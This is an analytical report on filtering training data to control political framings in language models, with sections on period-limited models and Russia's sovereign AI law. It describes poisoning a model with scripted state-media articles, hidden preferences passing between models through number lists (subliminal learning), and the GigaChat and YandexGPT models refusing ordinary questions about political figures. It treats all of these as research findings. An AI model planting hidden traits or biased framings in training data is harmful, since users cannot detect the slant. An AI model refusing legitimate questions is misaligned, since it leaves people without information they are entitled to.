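The result depends on having computation to spare. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens, chosen either at random or by quality from much larger collections. The models trained on text chosen for quality did better on eight common tests. This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, because neither set was small enough to run out. Selecting text by quality makes sense when a developer has only enough computation to train on part of the web.

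Mohri and colleagues predict that a model trained on all 240 trillion unfiltered tokens of one version of Common Crawl would outperform one trained on a standard filtered version, but only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. The prediction is highly uncertain because their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, and the full text is 24,000 times as large.

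Unfiltered text overtook text from that standard filter soonest when the sample was small. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens and about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Filtering may therefore start to hurt models in languages with little text, such as Ukrainian, long before it hurts English models, although the experiment did not test separate languages.

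A viewpoint filter would usually remove far less text than these quality filters, which discarded between 50% and 98%, so it should harm the model's performance less. The experiment also provides little evidence about the benefit of such a filter, because loss on ordinary web text doesn't penalize a model for reproducing that text's framings. A model that predicts web text better may reproduce those framings more faithfully.

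Mohri and colleagues do identify a case in which bad text causes lasting harm, which is text that looks normal but gives the wrong answer. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" should learn exactly that. In a simple theoretical model, they calculate how much a filter helps with such text. If P is the share of relevant passages that give the right answer, and the filter keeps a fraction w of these and a fraction u of the wrong ones, the loss on the right answer falls by

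−log(P + (1 − P) · u/w)

For a framing, the "right answer" is whichever term the developer prefers. In the earlier example, 30 of a hundred texts use the preferred term, and a filter keeps 90% of those and 10% of the others. This reduces the loss on that term by 0.97. If 95 of the texts already used the preferred term, the same filter would reduce the loss by only 0.05. A filter that keeps both kinds of text at the same rate leaves the loss unchanged, and one that removes a larger share of the texts that use the preferred term increases it.

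The team searched Common Crawl for documents about questions in four academic subjects and found at least twelve times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it, so filtering can help little with these questions. A filter could help most when the majority of texts use the term the developer wants to avoid, as may happen with political questions in a country whose government controls the press.

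### What a filter would leave in CulturaX

Waight and colleagues searched the open corpus CulturaX for Chinese state-coordinated media and found 3.1 million matches among its 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. Suppose a developer wants to remove all the matching documents.

A domain list is the simplest filtering tool, but a list of known government and news domains would miss 88% of the matching documents, or about 2.7 million.

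The list would also remove a lot of other text. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the team's web page about the corpus, government domains supply 1.65% of the 141.1 million Chinese documents with usable web addresses, or about 2.3 million pages. Almost exactly the same share of Chinese documents match state-coordinated media, but no more than 16% of the government pages can be among them. The other government pages would include notices, statistics and court records, which a developer might or might not want.

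A classifier could do much better. With a recall of 95%, it would leave about 155,000 of the matching documents. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also remove about 1.9 million of the 186.4 million other documents. To catch more matching documents, the developer would have to lower the classifier's threshold for removal, which would also raise the false positive rate. The table illustrates this tradeoff with invented pairs of rates.

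| Recall | False positive rate | Matching documents left | Other documents removed | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 155,000 | 1.9 million | 61% |
| 99% | 5% | 31,000 | 9.3 million | 25% |
| 99.8% | 10% | 6,200 | 18.6 million | 14% |

These rates are plausible. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of the corpus to reach 98% recall, even though its subject has a far more distinctive vocabulary than politics.

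In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, 6,400 scripted articles were enough to make the model's answers more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. The first filter in the table would leave 24 times as many documents. For several reasons, this comparison is too loose to show that even a very good filter would fail.

Concentration matters most, because a model's probabilities depend on the mix of texts as well as the number of any one kind. Llama was trained on the 6,400 articles with no other text in between. In the filtered corpus, only about one document in 1,200 would match, so a random sample of 6,400 documents would contain about five.

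The order also differed, because the articles came near the end of Llama's training, when text has the most influence. Its earlier training data contained little Chinese, so few other Chinese accounts of these subjects could offset the scripts. A larger model trained on a whole Chinese corpus would have many more such accounts, though it might also learn more from each article.

The share within a topic is a better guide than the total. For the keyword with the highest match rate, state-coordinated media made up 24% of the documents. If the first filter worked equally well there, the share would fall to about 1.6%, and the scripts would then have little direct influence on how often the model used one wording rather than another.

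But a classifier trained to recognize party news will probably make most of its mistakes on other political text. Suppose it wrongly removed 20% of the documents on that topic that did not come from the scripts, instead of 1%. The share of state-coordinated media would still be only about 2%, but the lost documents would include independent reporting and criticism that censors had already made scarce.

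Exact matching would avoid many of these errors. Waight and colleagues had over 700,000 state-coordinated articles to compare with the corpus, and a developer with the same collection could remove every match. This is possible only because researchers spent years tracing the scripts. Exact matching would also miss any article that expresses the official view in different words.

### Why framings are a harder target than facts

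The success of *Deep Ignorance* depended on its subject. The knowledge was specialized, so a small share of documents contained it, and those documents used terms that rarely appear elsewhere. Experts could select good examples. The team could also tell whether the filtering had worked, because a model without the knowledge scores about 25% on four-option questions.

Framings lack most of these features. "Reunification" and "annexation" are ordinary words that occur in many contexts, and a report can favour one side using only words that both sides accept. Many pages that contain a framing are mainly about something else. A travel guide, for example, may mention in passing which country a territory belongs to.

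Viewpoints also have no equivalent of a score of 25%. A model can lack knowledge of a laboratory technique and still be useful for almost everything else. But a model's answer about a war has to use some name for it and either state who started it or visibly avoid the question. Removing one framing makes room for another, so a developer has to decide which should replace it. That requires choosing the whole mix of texts, and deciding which documents to remove is only part of that choice.

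Political slant is also difficult to label. Waight and colleagues' assistants mostly agreed on whether one text had copied another, but judging whether an article is slanted is much harder. Rathi and Radford found that random labelling errors weaken a filter, and errors in labelling slant are unlikely to be random. Annotators from one country may overlook the assumptions they share and mark only those of their opponents. A classifier trained on their labels would then remove one side's framing while treating the other's as neutral.

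Some methods that reduce the computation needed for labelling would also work less well for viewpoints. Busa-Fekete and colleagues sort billions of documents into groups of similar texts, so that a language model only has to rate a sample from each group. If nearly all the samples are good or nearly all are bad, the program keeps or discards the whole group. Otherwise it divides the group and repeats the process. This saves work only when good and bad documents fall into different groups. Two opposing accounts of the same battle would probably fall into the same group because they mention the same people and places, so the program might have to keep dividing until it reached single documents.

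Experiments with toxic language suggest that facts and framings do differ in this way. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training than unfiltered ones. They ran further tests on models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to retraining. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to write in a certain way can arise without any particular facts. They also speculate that a model may need to have seen toxic text to recognize and avoid it.

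Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation. A model that has never seen medical words can easily refuse medical questions, but toxic sentences use familiar words in a different way. Framings often use familiar words differently too. For example, a model that has never read Russian state media has still read the words "special", "military" and "operation" many times.

There are reasons to be more optimistic. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to traits such as a model's character, and they cite many studies in which filtering reduced toxicity. A developer also only needs a model to stop preferring a framing, even if it can still write it, which is much easier than keeping dangerous knowledge from a determined attacker. Some framings also have a fixed vocabulary, such as party slogans or "special military operation", that is nearly as easy to find as a technical term.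 On balance, filtering should work fairly well against set phrases and copied articles, but much less well against stance.

To settle part of this, researchers could train three identical models from scratch: one on the Chinese part of CulturaX, one on the same text without the 3.1 million matching documents, and one without 3.1 million other documents on the same topics. They could then ask all three models Waight and colleagues' questions about China. The third model is necessary because removing so much political text could change the answers regardless of who wrote it. If the second model's answers were clearly less favourable to China than the third's, filtering would have reduced framing transfer. If their answers were similar, the framing would have to come mostly from the rest of the corpus. At the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, this is expensive but feasible, since a $476,000 computing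 contract covered all the pretraining for that project.

### Acceptable text that filters remove

The best-known example of a filter removing the wrong text is from C4, the English corpus that Google released in 2019. Google discarded every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A page about gay rights or sexual health can easily contain a listed word without being offensive, and a word that is rude in one group's English may be ordinary in another's.

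Rathi and Radford cite the study as evidence that unwanted words often occur in otherwise acceptable documents. O'Brien and colleagues cite it among studies of cultural bias in content moderation. The two problems are related, because a word list reflects its compilers' idea of normal speech. C4's makers were trying to remove obscenity and apparently did not mean to exclude anyone's point of view, but the filter changed whose writing the model learned from.

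Developers have since improved on that list. *Deep Ignorance* required two terms instead of one. It also kept only terms reasonably specific to the hazardous subject, meaning that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in a set of biology papers were in hazardous papers. A political filter could use the same rule, but it would need a reference collection of acceptable text about the same events. Without one, the rule would select the names of places and politicians, so the filter would remove the topic instead of the framing.

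The simplest way for a developer to check for this damage before training is to sample the removed documents, record who wrote them and what they are about, and compare them with the documents that remain. Standard tests are a poor substitute because they mostly measure school subjects and common sense. A Taiwanese developer who removed every page that mentions Beijing would probably see little change in the model's mathematics score.

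### Traits that pass through filtered data

All of these filters depend on a trait leaving some trace in the text that a person or a program could recognize. Cloud and colleagues reported an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named the teacher's favourite more often than before.

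The transfer required the teacher and the student to share a base model. The teacher's preference seems to have slightly changed which digits it chose, and when a student with nearly the same weights learned to imitate those digits, it moved towards the same preference. A student built on a different base model could learn the digits without picking up the preference. Filtering the text by meaning could not have caught this, because the lists contained only numbers.

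More recent work makes the effect look fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. LoRA is a common method that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers alongside it. The transfer was strongest when this set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's numbers.

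The effect of training on a teacher's numbers also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, the same trained model named the wolf in 12.9% of answers. The researchers could remove most of the effect by switching off the model's added parameters at a single word of the system prompt, the name "Qwen".

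These results make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for political framings in base models, because pretraining normally adjusts all of a model's weights and most of the text comes from unrelated sources. They don't rule it out in post-training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service, whose workings Nief and colleagues could not examine. None of their tests involved political views, and a simple preference for an animal may not behave like a view of a government.

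The finding is most relevant to developers who use a model to write training examples for another version of the same model. A developer who builds a national model on Qwen and then uses Qwen to generate its post-training data would meet the condition of a shared base. Choosing a teacher with a different base model should avoid that risk, but it would not keep out framings that the teacher states openly, which are a more common problem. The stories, dialogues and translations that developers usually generate give a teacher's assumptions many more ways to reach the student than a list of numbers does.

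## Models trained only on text from before 1913 or 1930

Models trained only on old text are the strictest test so far of whether a developer can confine a model to one context. The developer can filter a corpus by date using only the year each document was written, without judging its content as filtering by viewpoint requires. Anyone can then check the finished model by testing it on later events, about which it should have no information.

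Most people who train models only on old text want a model without hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. Prompting can't remove that knowledge from a model trained on modern text either. The three work on economic history at the University of Zurich, where they helped build the Ranke-4B family of models. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists five versions, with training text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

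*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, the largest of these models. The researchers want to study, among other things, how well a model can predict the future and whether it can learn to program without being trained on text about digital computers. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which a team from several universities, including Waterloo and Oxford, built for research in history and language. Its cutoff is 1913, the last year before the First World War.

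Others have tried the method outside English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small Polish models that an independent researcher in Warsaw trained for about $104 in rented computing. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) applies the method to classical Chinese, with a cutoff at the First Opium War.

| Model | Intended end of the text | Size of the corpus (tokens) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
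| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 1918 | 6.7 billion | up to 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 (Chinese) | 1840 | 1.2 billion | 983 million |

Asking a modern model to write in an old style would be much cheaper than training one on old text, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style. Kocur measured the same problem through spelling. Before 1918, many Polish printers used the ending *-cya*, which was later spelled *-cja*. Two modern Polish models used *-cja* at least 95% of the time, even when the prompt introduced the text as an extract from a 1905 newspaper. After four training passes over old newsprint, they still used *-cja* 45% and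 77% of the time, while Kocur's largest model used it 3% of the time.

### What went into the 1913 model

Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus consists of digitized books from Harvard's library. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The texts date from 1700 to 1913, and most are from the 19th century.

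Luo and colleagues selected texts by catalogue date, then had to clean them because scans of old books often contain newer writing. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes, web addresses, and lines naming publishers or editors. They also trained their own tokenizer on the corpus, since an existing one would have had modern words in its vocabulary. The Talkie team added a classifier to find anachronistic word sequences and remove the whole documents containing them.

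### Testing for knowledge of later events

To find out whether anything had slipped through, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They gave each model a sentence describing an event and its year, and measured how improbable the model found it. Their measure is the next-token loss for the sentence, converted to bits and divided by the sentence's length, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable:

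bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. The average for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly the same across the decades. The cutoff clearly had an effect, but the average covers so many events that it would barely change if TypewriterLM had learned about a few of the later ones.

The second test therefore used direct questions about whether the models knew of an event and when it took place. The strict criterion required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed criterion required only the information. The version of TypewriterLM with the most post-training met the strict criterion for 6.2% of the events up to 1913 and for one of the 1,168 later ones (0.1%). It met the relaxed criterion for 20.3% and 0.6%, respectively. Talkie did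 much better on the earlier events, meeting the strict criterion for 34.5% and the relaxed one for 53.3%. Of 1,025 later events, it met the strict criterion for none and the relaxed one for 0.9%.

These leakage rates look tiny partly because the models retain so little of their training text. If TypewriterLM can recall only one in sixteen of the events its corpus covers, then each later event it recalls suggests that the corpus covers about sixteen such events. The true number could well be higher, since later documents probably mention an event less often than the rest of the corpus mentions the Battle of Waterloo.

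Talkie's strict score of zero is also misleading. Levine and colleagues report that the same 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws.

The relaxed criterion has the opposite weakness, because a model can meet it by guessing. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether American economic growth in a given quarter was above 2%, giving them only the date. Models that could not have known most of the answers still scored up to 0.64 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. A few correct details about a later event are therefore weak evidence of a leak unless the model does better than one that could not have read about it.

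### Serials dated by their first issue

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaked answers to likely sources. TypewriterLM placed the founding of the Czechoslovak republic in November 1918, and its corpus contained a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions the new state and the year. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and its corpus contained a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that discusses the act.

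Both publications are serials. The Harvard dataset gives each item one main date, which for a book is the year of printing. For a journal or other serial, it can be the year the series began, which was 1882 for the first publication and 1789 for the second. When serials are dated this way, a filter that accepts everything dated 1913 or earlier also accepts every later volume of a series that began by 1913.

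A search for later years in the text itself could have flagged both volumes. Kocur searched the Polish corpus for such years and for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", and removed 3,733 documents in all, including some duplicates. The results needed a lot of manual checking. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error had changed the year 1289 in an encyclopedia to 1989.

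After training, Kocur discovered that at least 90 later documents remained in the corpus. Most were recent translations, because the online library that supplied them classifies a translation by the period of the original work. The others were volumes of a late-1930s Polish translation of Proust. Later text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, depending on how many doubtful cases are counted.

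Liu had no publication dates and initially dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because Liang is also the name of a dynasty. The resulting corpus contained hardly any text from after 1644 except for scattered material from the late 19th and 20th centuries. When given the list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, the model trained on this corpus continued with the next name, which came into use in 1851.

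For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date each book from its title, category and opening lines, then deleted paragraphs that contained certain later names. Searching the result for the same names could only confirm that the deletion had worked, just as a Chinese developer learns little by checking a corpus with the classifier that filtered it. Liu therefore also searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and found prefaces from the 1840s, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books that may be too recent. Liu's tests on the finished model would not have revealed any of these.

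A date filter can also remove knowledge the builder wanted to keep, because people write about most events afterwards. Officials compiled the court records for 1821 to 1850 in 1856, so Liu's model has much less information about the last two decades before its cutoff than about earlier ones. Laws that require a closed national corpus would make developers depend on similar catalogue records to establish a document's origin instead of its date.

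### Modern teachers

Later ideas can also enter in post-training, because no example chatbot answers exist from 1913. Modern people or models can write them, but those examples contain modern vocabulary and reflect modern ideas of what makes a reply helpful.

The Talkie team first made requests and answers from passages in old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing. These weren't enough to make the model follow instructions well, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues accept that this makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After the training, the smaller version answered in the style of internet lists.

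Luo and colleagues were stricter. They built each answer from a passage written before 1914, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any other words but allowed small changes, such as a different word ending or a corrected scanning error. Numbers also had to come from the passage.

Modern models were still involved in this. Claude wrote the first thousand questions, which people reviewed, and a language model ranked the answers. The 1913 model learned from these examples to write questions itself, and a language model again selected the best of the resulting pairs. The rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but it can't filter out a modern preference in the choice of passages, or a modern opinion expressed entirely in old words.

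Göttlich and colleagues write that they fine-tuned Ranke-4B only on texts available before each cutoff. Kocur and Liu avoided the risk of introducing later text during fine-tuning by releasing only base models, which are harder for most people to use.

Modern models can contaminate the corpus during transcription. Levine and colleagues tried newer text-recognition systems, which are built on modern models and read old pages more accurately than traditional systems. The newer systems sometimes inserted modern facts into the text.

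### Later values without later facts

Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into TypewriterLM without their test detecting it. A single answer can't reveal a leaked value the way a correct answer about 1964 reveals a leaked fact. Some people in 1913 already supported votes for women and opposed segregation, so a model that takes either position may have learned it from text of the time.

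The leaked answer about the Civil Rights Act gave the year and also expressed a value, crediting the act with having "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers" to services and schools. The test detected the leak because the answer named a datable event. If the same volume had changed how the model writes about race in general without teaching it the name of the act, a test based on a list of events would have missed the change.

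A better test could follow one of Liu's experiments. Liu trained two small models on the same text, but gave one of them 2.7% more text, from court records and books that were mostly later. Liu then compared the probabilities that each model gave to historical accounts of events before 1821 and after 1840. Relative to a modern model, the later accounts were 33% more improbable than the earlier ones for the model without the extra text, and 16% more improbable for the model with it. Researchers could likewise train a model with and without the late volumes of Harvard's serials, then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to opposing statements about race or women's suffrage. This would measure the influence of later text that they already know about, but wouldn't help them find other later text in the training data.

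### The cost in ability

Restricting the training text to a closed corpus made the models weaker. The table shows scores from Luo and colleagues on two sets of school science questions and on HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Science, easier (%) | Science, harder (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
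|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie needed more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to do about as well on HellaSwag. The most obvious reason is the shortage of text. HPLT 3.0, the open web collection, has about 550 times as many tokens as TypewriterLM's corpus.

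Transcription errors also weaken these models. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%, but it cannot repair all the damage. Kocur tried to correct 20 scanned passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because the scanning software had mixed up columns or articles. A developer who trains a model only on present-day text from one country would not have this problem.

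The tests make these models look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues picked HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of them in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which cut the gap from 30 points to 14. If the rewriting had only made the questions easier or harder, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a "modern twin", a model with the same design but trained on web text. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the difference between their scores.

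A test based on old texts suits these models better, but only in part. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions written from English-language sources published between 1831 and 1930. Talkie's base version ranked first among open models when they were compared on the probabilities they gave to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones. When models had to write their own answers, Talkie's conversational version scored far below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 33 out of 100 against Astra's 71 on tasks such as composing a passage for a particular magazine and year, and 23 against 96 on knowledge and inference.

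GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date more closely than Talkie did, so the latest general models follow instructions about period style much better than those of 2025. But they tend to exaggerate. Underwood and colleagues describe dialogue full of misplaced "thees and thous" and women who are too pious. Talkie's probabilities are closer to those of real period text, which makes it useful for studying what people of the time were likely to write. In conversation, though, Talkie is less convincing than the modern model, because its lack of general ability hurts it more than hindsight hurts the modern model.

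### Period vocabulary and period prejudice

Despite the leaks, excluding later text changed these models' knowledge and writing. When Kocur's largest model completed a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if this were a union of dynasties. The model's loss was about 3.9 bits per byte on words from after 1918 and 0.9 on period words, whereas the two sets were about equally predictable for a modern Polish model. The result was the same for words such as "penicillin" and "radar", which Kocur had not used to filter the corpus.

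The English models have absorbed old manners and meanings too. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces an answer from Talkie on how a gentleman should leave his visiting card, with advice to call no more than once a fortnight in winter. TypewriterLM defines a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its answer to a question about "matches" doesn't mention the kind that light a fire.

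A cutoff in 1913 does not give a model the outlook of a person living in 1913. TypewriterLM learned from two centuries of writing, in which horse-drawn coaches appear alongside trains pulled by locomotives. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes such a model as "a simulated collectivity". Almost four fifths of Kocur's corpus comes from the Jagiellonian Digital Library, so the model trained on it also reflects what that library collected and scanned.

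The models also reproduce views that their builders reject. When Kocur gave two of the Polish models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a statistical report, with invented and contradictory figures. The phrase itself makes such text likely, so Kocur also tried prompts that mention no group. About 12% of the 2,577 continuations named a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Five modern language models graded a similar set, and the share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%.

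Kocur argues that suppressing this material would make the models less useful for historical research, but advises against offering them to the public without a filter and a clear explanation. The Ranke-4B team plans to set rules for access to sensitive content, and Luo and colleagues plan to add warnings and guardrails to future releases. Adding guardrails through further training would put modern values into the model, whereas filtering its answers or limiting who may use it would leave the model unchanged.

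## National models in Russia and Ukraine built on foreign ones

Russia and Ukraine each want a language model that gives their own account of the war between them and the history behind it. Training on a closed corpus can make a model much less capable, as models trained only on old text show, though using only domestic text seems the surest way to get the desired account. Russia's government proposed a domestic-only corpus in March 2026 and dropped the idea three months later. Ukraine never tried this approach and is adapting a Google model.

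### The Russian-only rule and its critics

The draft law that Russia's digital ministry published in mid-March set out three kinds of approved model: "sovereign", "national" and "trusted". Developers who wanted sovereign or national status would have had to train their models only on data of Russian origin, and only Russian citizens could have done the work. Trusted models, meant for government bodies and critical infrastructure, would have had to meet even stricter requirements.

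Large companies objected within weeks. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan*, an article in the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media that relies on The Moscow Times, reports that the oil company Rosneft called development in isolation from global technology unworkable. Rosneft said Russia lacked the computing infrastructure and enough suitable Russian text, and it asked the government to let developers use public internet text such as Wikipedia, wherever it was hosted. Several business associations added that no existing Russian model would qualify, because most Russian developers relied on foreign components and open datasets.

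The rule would also have been hard to apply. A language identifier can't tell whether Russian text is of Russian origin, because people in Ukraine and Kazakhstan also write in Russian, as do Russian journalists in exile. Even a news site in Moscow may carry translated foreign reports. Developers would have needed a list of approved sources, which would have shrunk the corpus further.

In June the government circulated a revised bill that dropped the trusted category and the rules on Russian data and Russian citizens. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* adds that the new version gave no power to ban foreign models. Experts had pointed out that many Russian services run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products.

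But the requirement that models respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" stayed in the bill despite the companies' objections. The Association of European Businesses had argued that values such as "strong families" and "the priority of the spiritual over the material" are not legal categories and can't be a basis for approving software.

### Sovereign and national models in the law

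Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* reports that the lower house passed the bill on July 8. The upper house approved it on July 17. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported Vladimir Putin's signature on July 26 in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the law covers "large foundational models", which have at least a billion parameters, perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or better, and serve as a base for other software. "National model" here means one of two legal statuses that a developer can apply for, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. The last row of the table comes from draft rules of November 2026, and the other rows come from the law.

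| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian legal entity | Russian legal entity |
| Components | Russian only | May include foreign ones under an open licence |
| Users' requests and data | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
| Answers | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional values" | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional values" |
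| Minimum computing power per cluster | 4 exaflops | 1 exaflop |

The main provisions took effect on September 1, 2026. From March 1, 2027, the government may name cases in which organizations can use only sovereign or national models. Information systems that use another model by that date have until September 1, 2032 to switch, provided they process and store their data in Russia. The explanatory note mentions mainly state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list of cases may be longer.

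Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko presented the two statuses as a way to "mark" Russian AI for support, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The assessment is voluntary, but a developer that passes it gains access to state aid and government contracts (BFM.ru, *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*, 2026).

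A company could therefore take an openly licensed Chinese model, train it further on Russian text and apply for national status. The resulting model would keep whatever it had learned from the Chinese developer's corpus and post-training. Sovereign status does not allow a foreign base model, but since the June revision it has not required Russian training text. An unnamed industry source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

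### The English text in a sovereign model

GigaChat is a model from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes an open version that they trained from scratch. This version has 20 billion parameters and uses about 3.3 billion of them for each token.

The developers took the web part of the corpus from Common Crawl's archives for 2017 to 2023. It contains 4.4 trillion tokens, of which 63.76% are English, 26.49% are Russian, and most of the rest are Portuguese and Arabic. They added 630 billion tokens from books, academic articles and encyclopedias, and 230 billion tokens of computer code.

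About 1.2 trillion tokens of the web text are in Russian. The March draft would have made the developers give up at least the other 3.2 trillion, along with any Russian-language text from abroad. The law as passed lets them keep everything. "Sovereign" refers to who built a model and where it runs, so a model can qualify even if most of its training text came from English-speaking countries. These figures are for the open model, and the bank may use a different mixture for its larger commercial ones.

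In late November Putin said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to people. That is a fair description of framing transfer, and GigaChat's corpus gives him reason to worry. Answers in Russian should depend most on the Russian text, but text in other languages also affects them. If Sberbank wants GigaChat to give the state's account of events, it probably can't rely on the corpus alone.

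### How GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse

Noels and colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium included GigaChat and YandexGPT in their comparison of 14 models in six languages. They asked each model to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six languages it supported, and collected 156,486 answers.

Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but both Russian models refused very often in Russian. They also refused most often when the person was born in Russia. YandexGPT had a high refusal rate in Spanish too, which a policy aimed at Russian readers doesn't explain. Still, none of the other models clearly concentrated its refusals in its developer's main language.

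The researchers sorted refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is a technical message in place of an answer. A canned refusal repeats the same text word for word in reply to questions about quite different people. A generated refusal is one the model composes itself, so its wording varies. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave canned refusals, which were otherwise rare. For example, when the researchers asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, YandexGPT linked to Yandex's search page and said that many websites had information on the topic.

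A canned refusal suggests that a program outside the model intervened, as apparently happened when Yandex's assistant Alice withdrew its answer about Bucha. A generated refusal usually comes from post-training, although some models said they didn't know the person. YandexGPT also gave many generated refusals. As with the Chinese models, neither kind of refusal is much evidence about the training corpus.

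Noels and colleagues also counted an omission as soft censorship if a model left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models describing the same person mentioned. YandexGPT was among the models that left out the most. But its answers were short, and most of the models used for comparison were Western, so this is weaker evidence than the refusals.

The Policy Genome audit of January 2026 found nearly the opposite pattern for Alice, which refused most questions about the war in English and none in Russian. The two results can both be right, because the Ghent researchers tested a 2024 version of YandexGPT outside the consumer product and asked about people instead of disputed events. Yandex may find it safer to say nothing about a Russian politician, while Alice can repeat an official account of the war.

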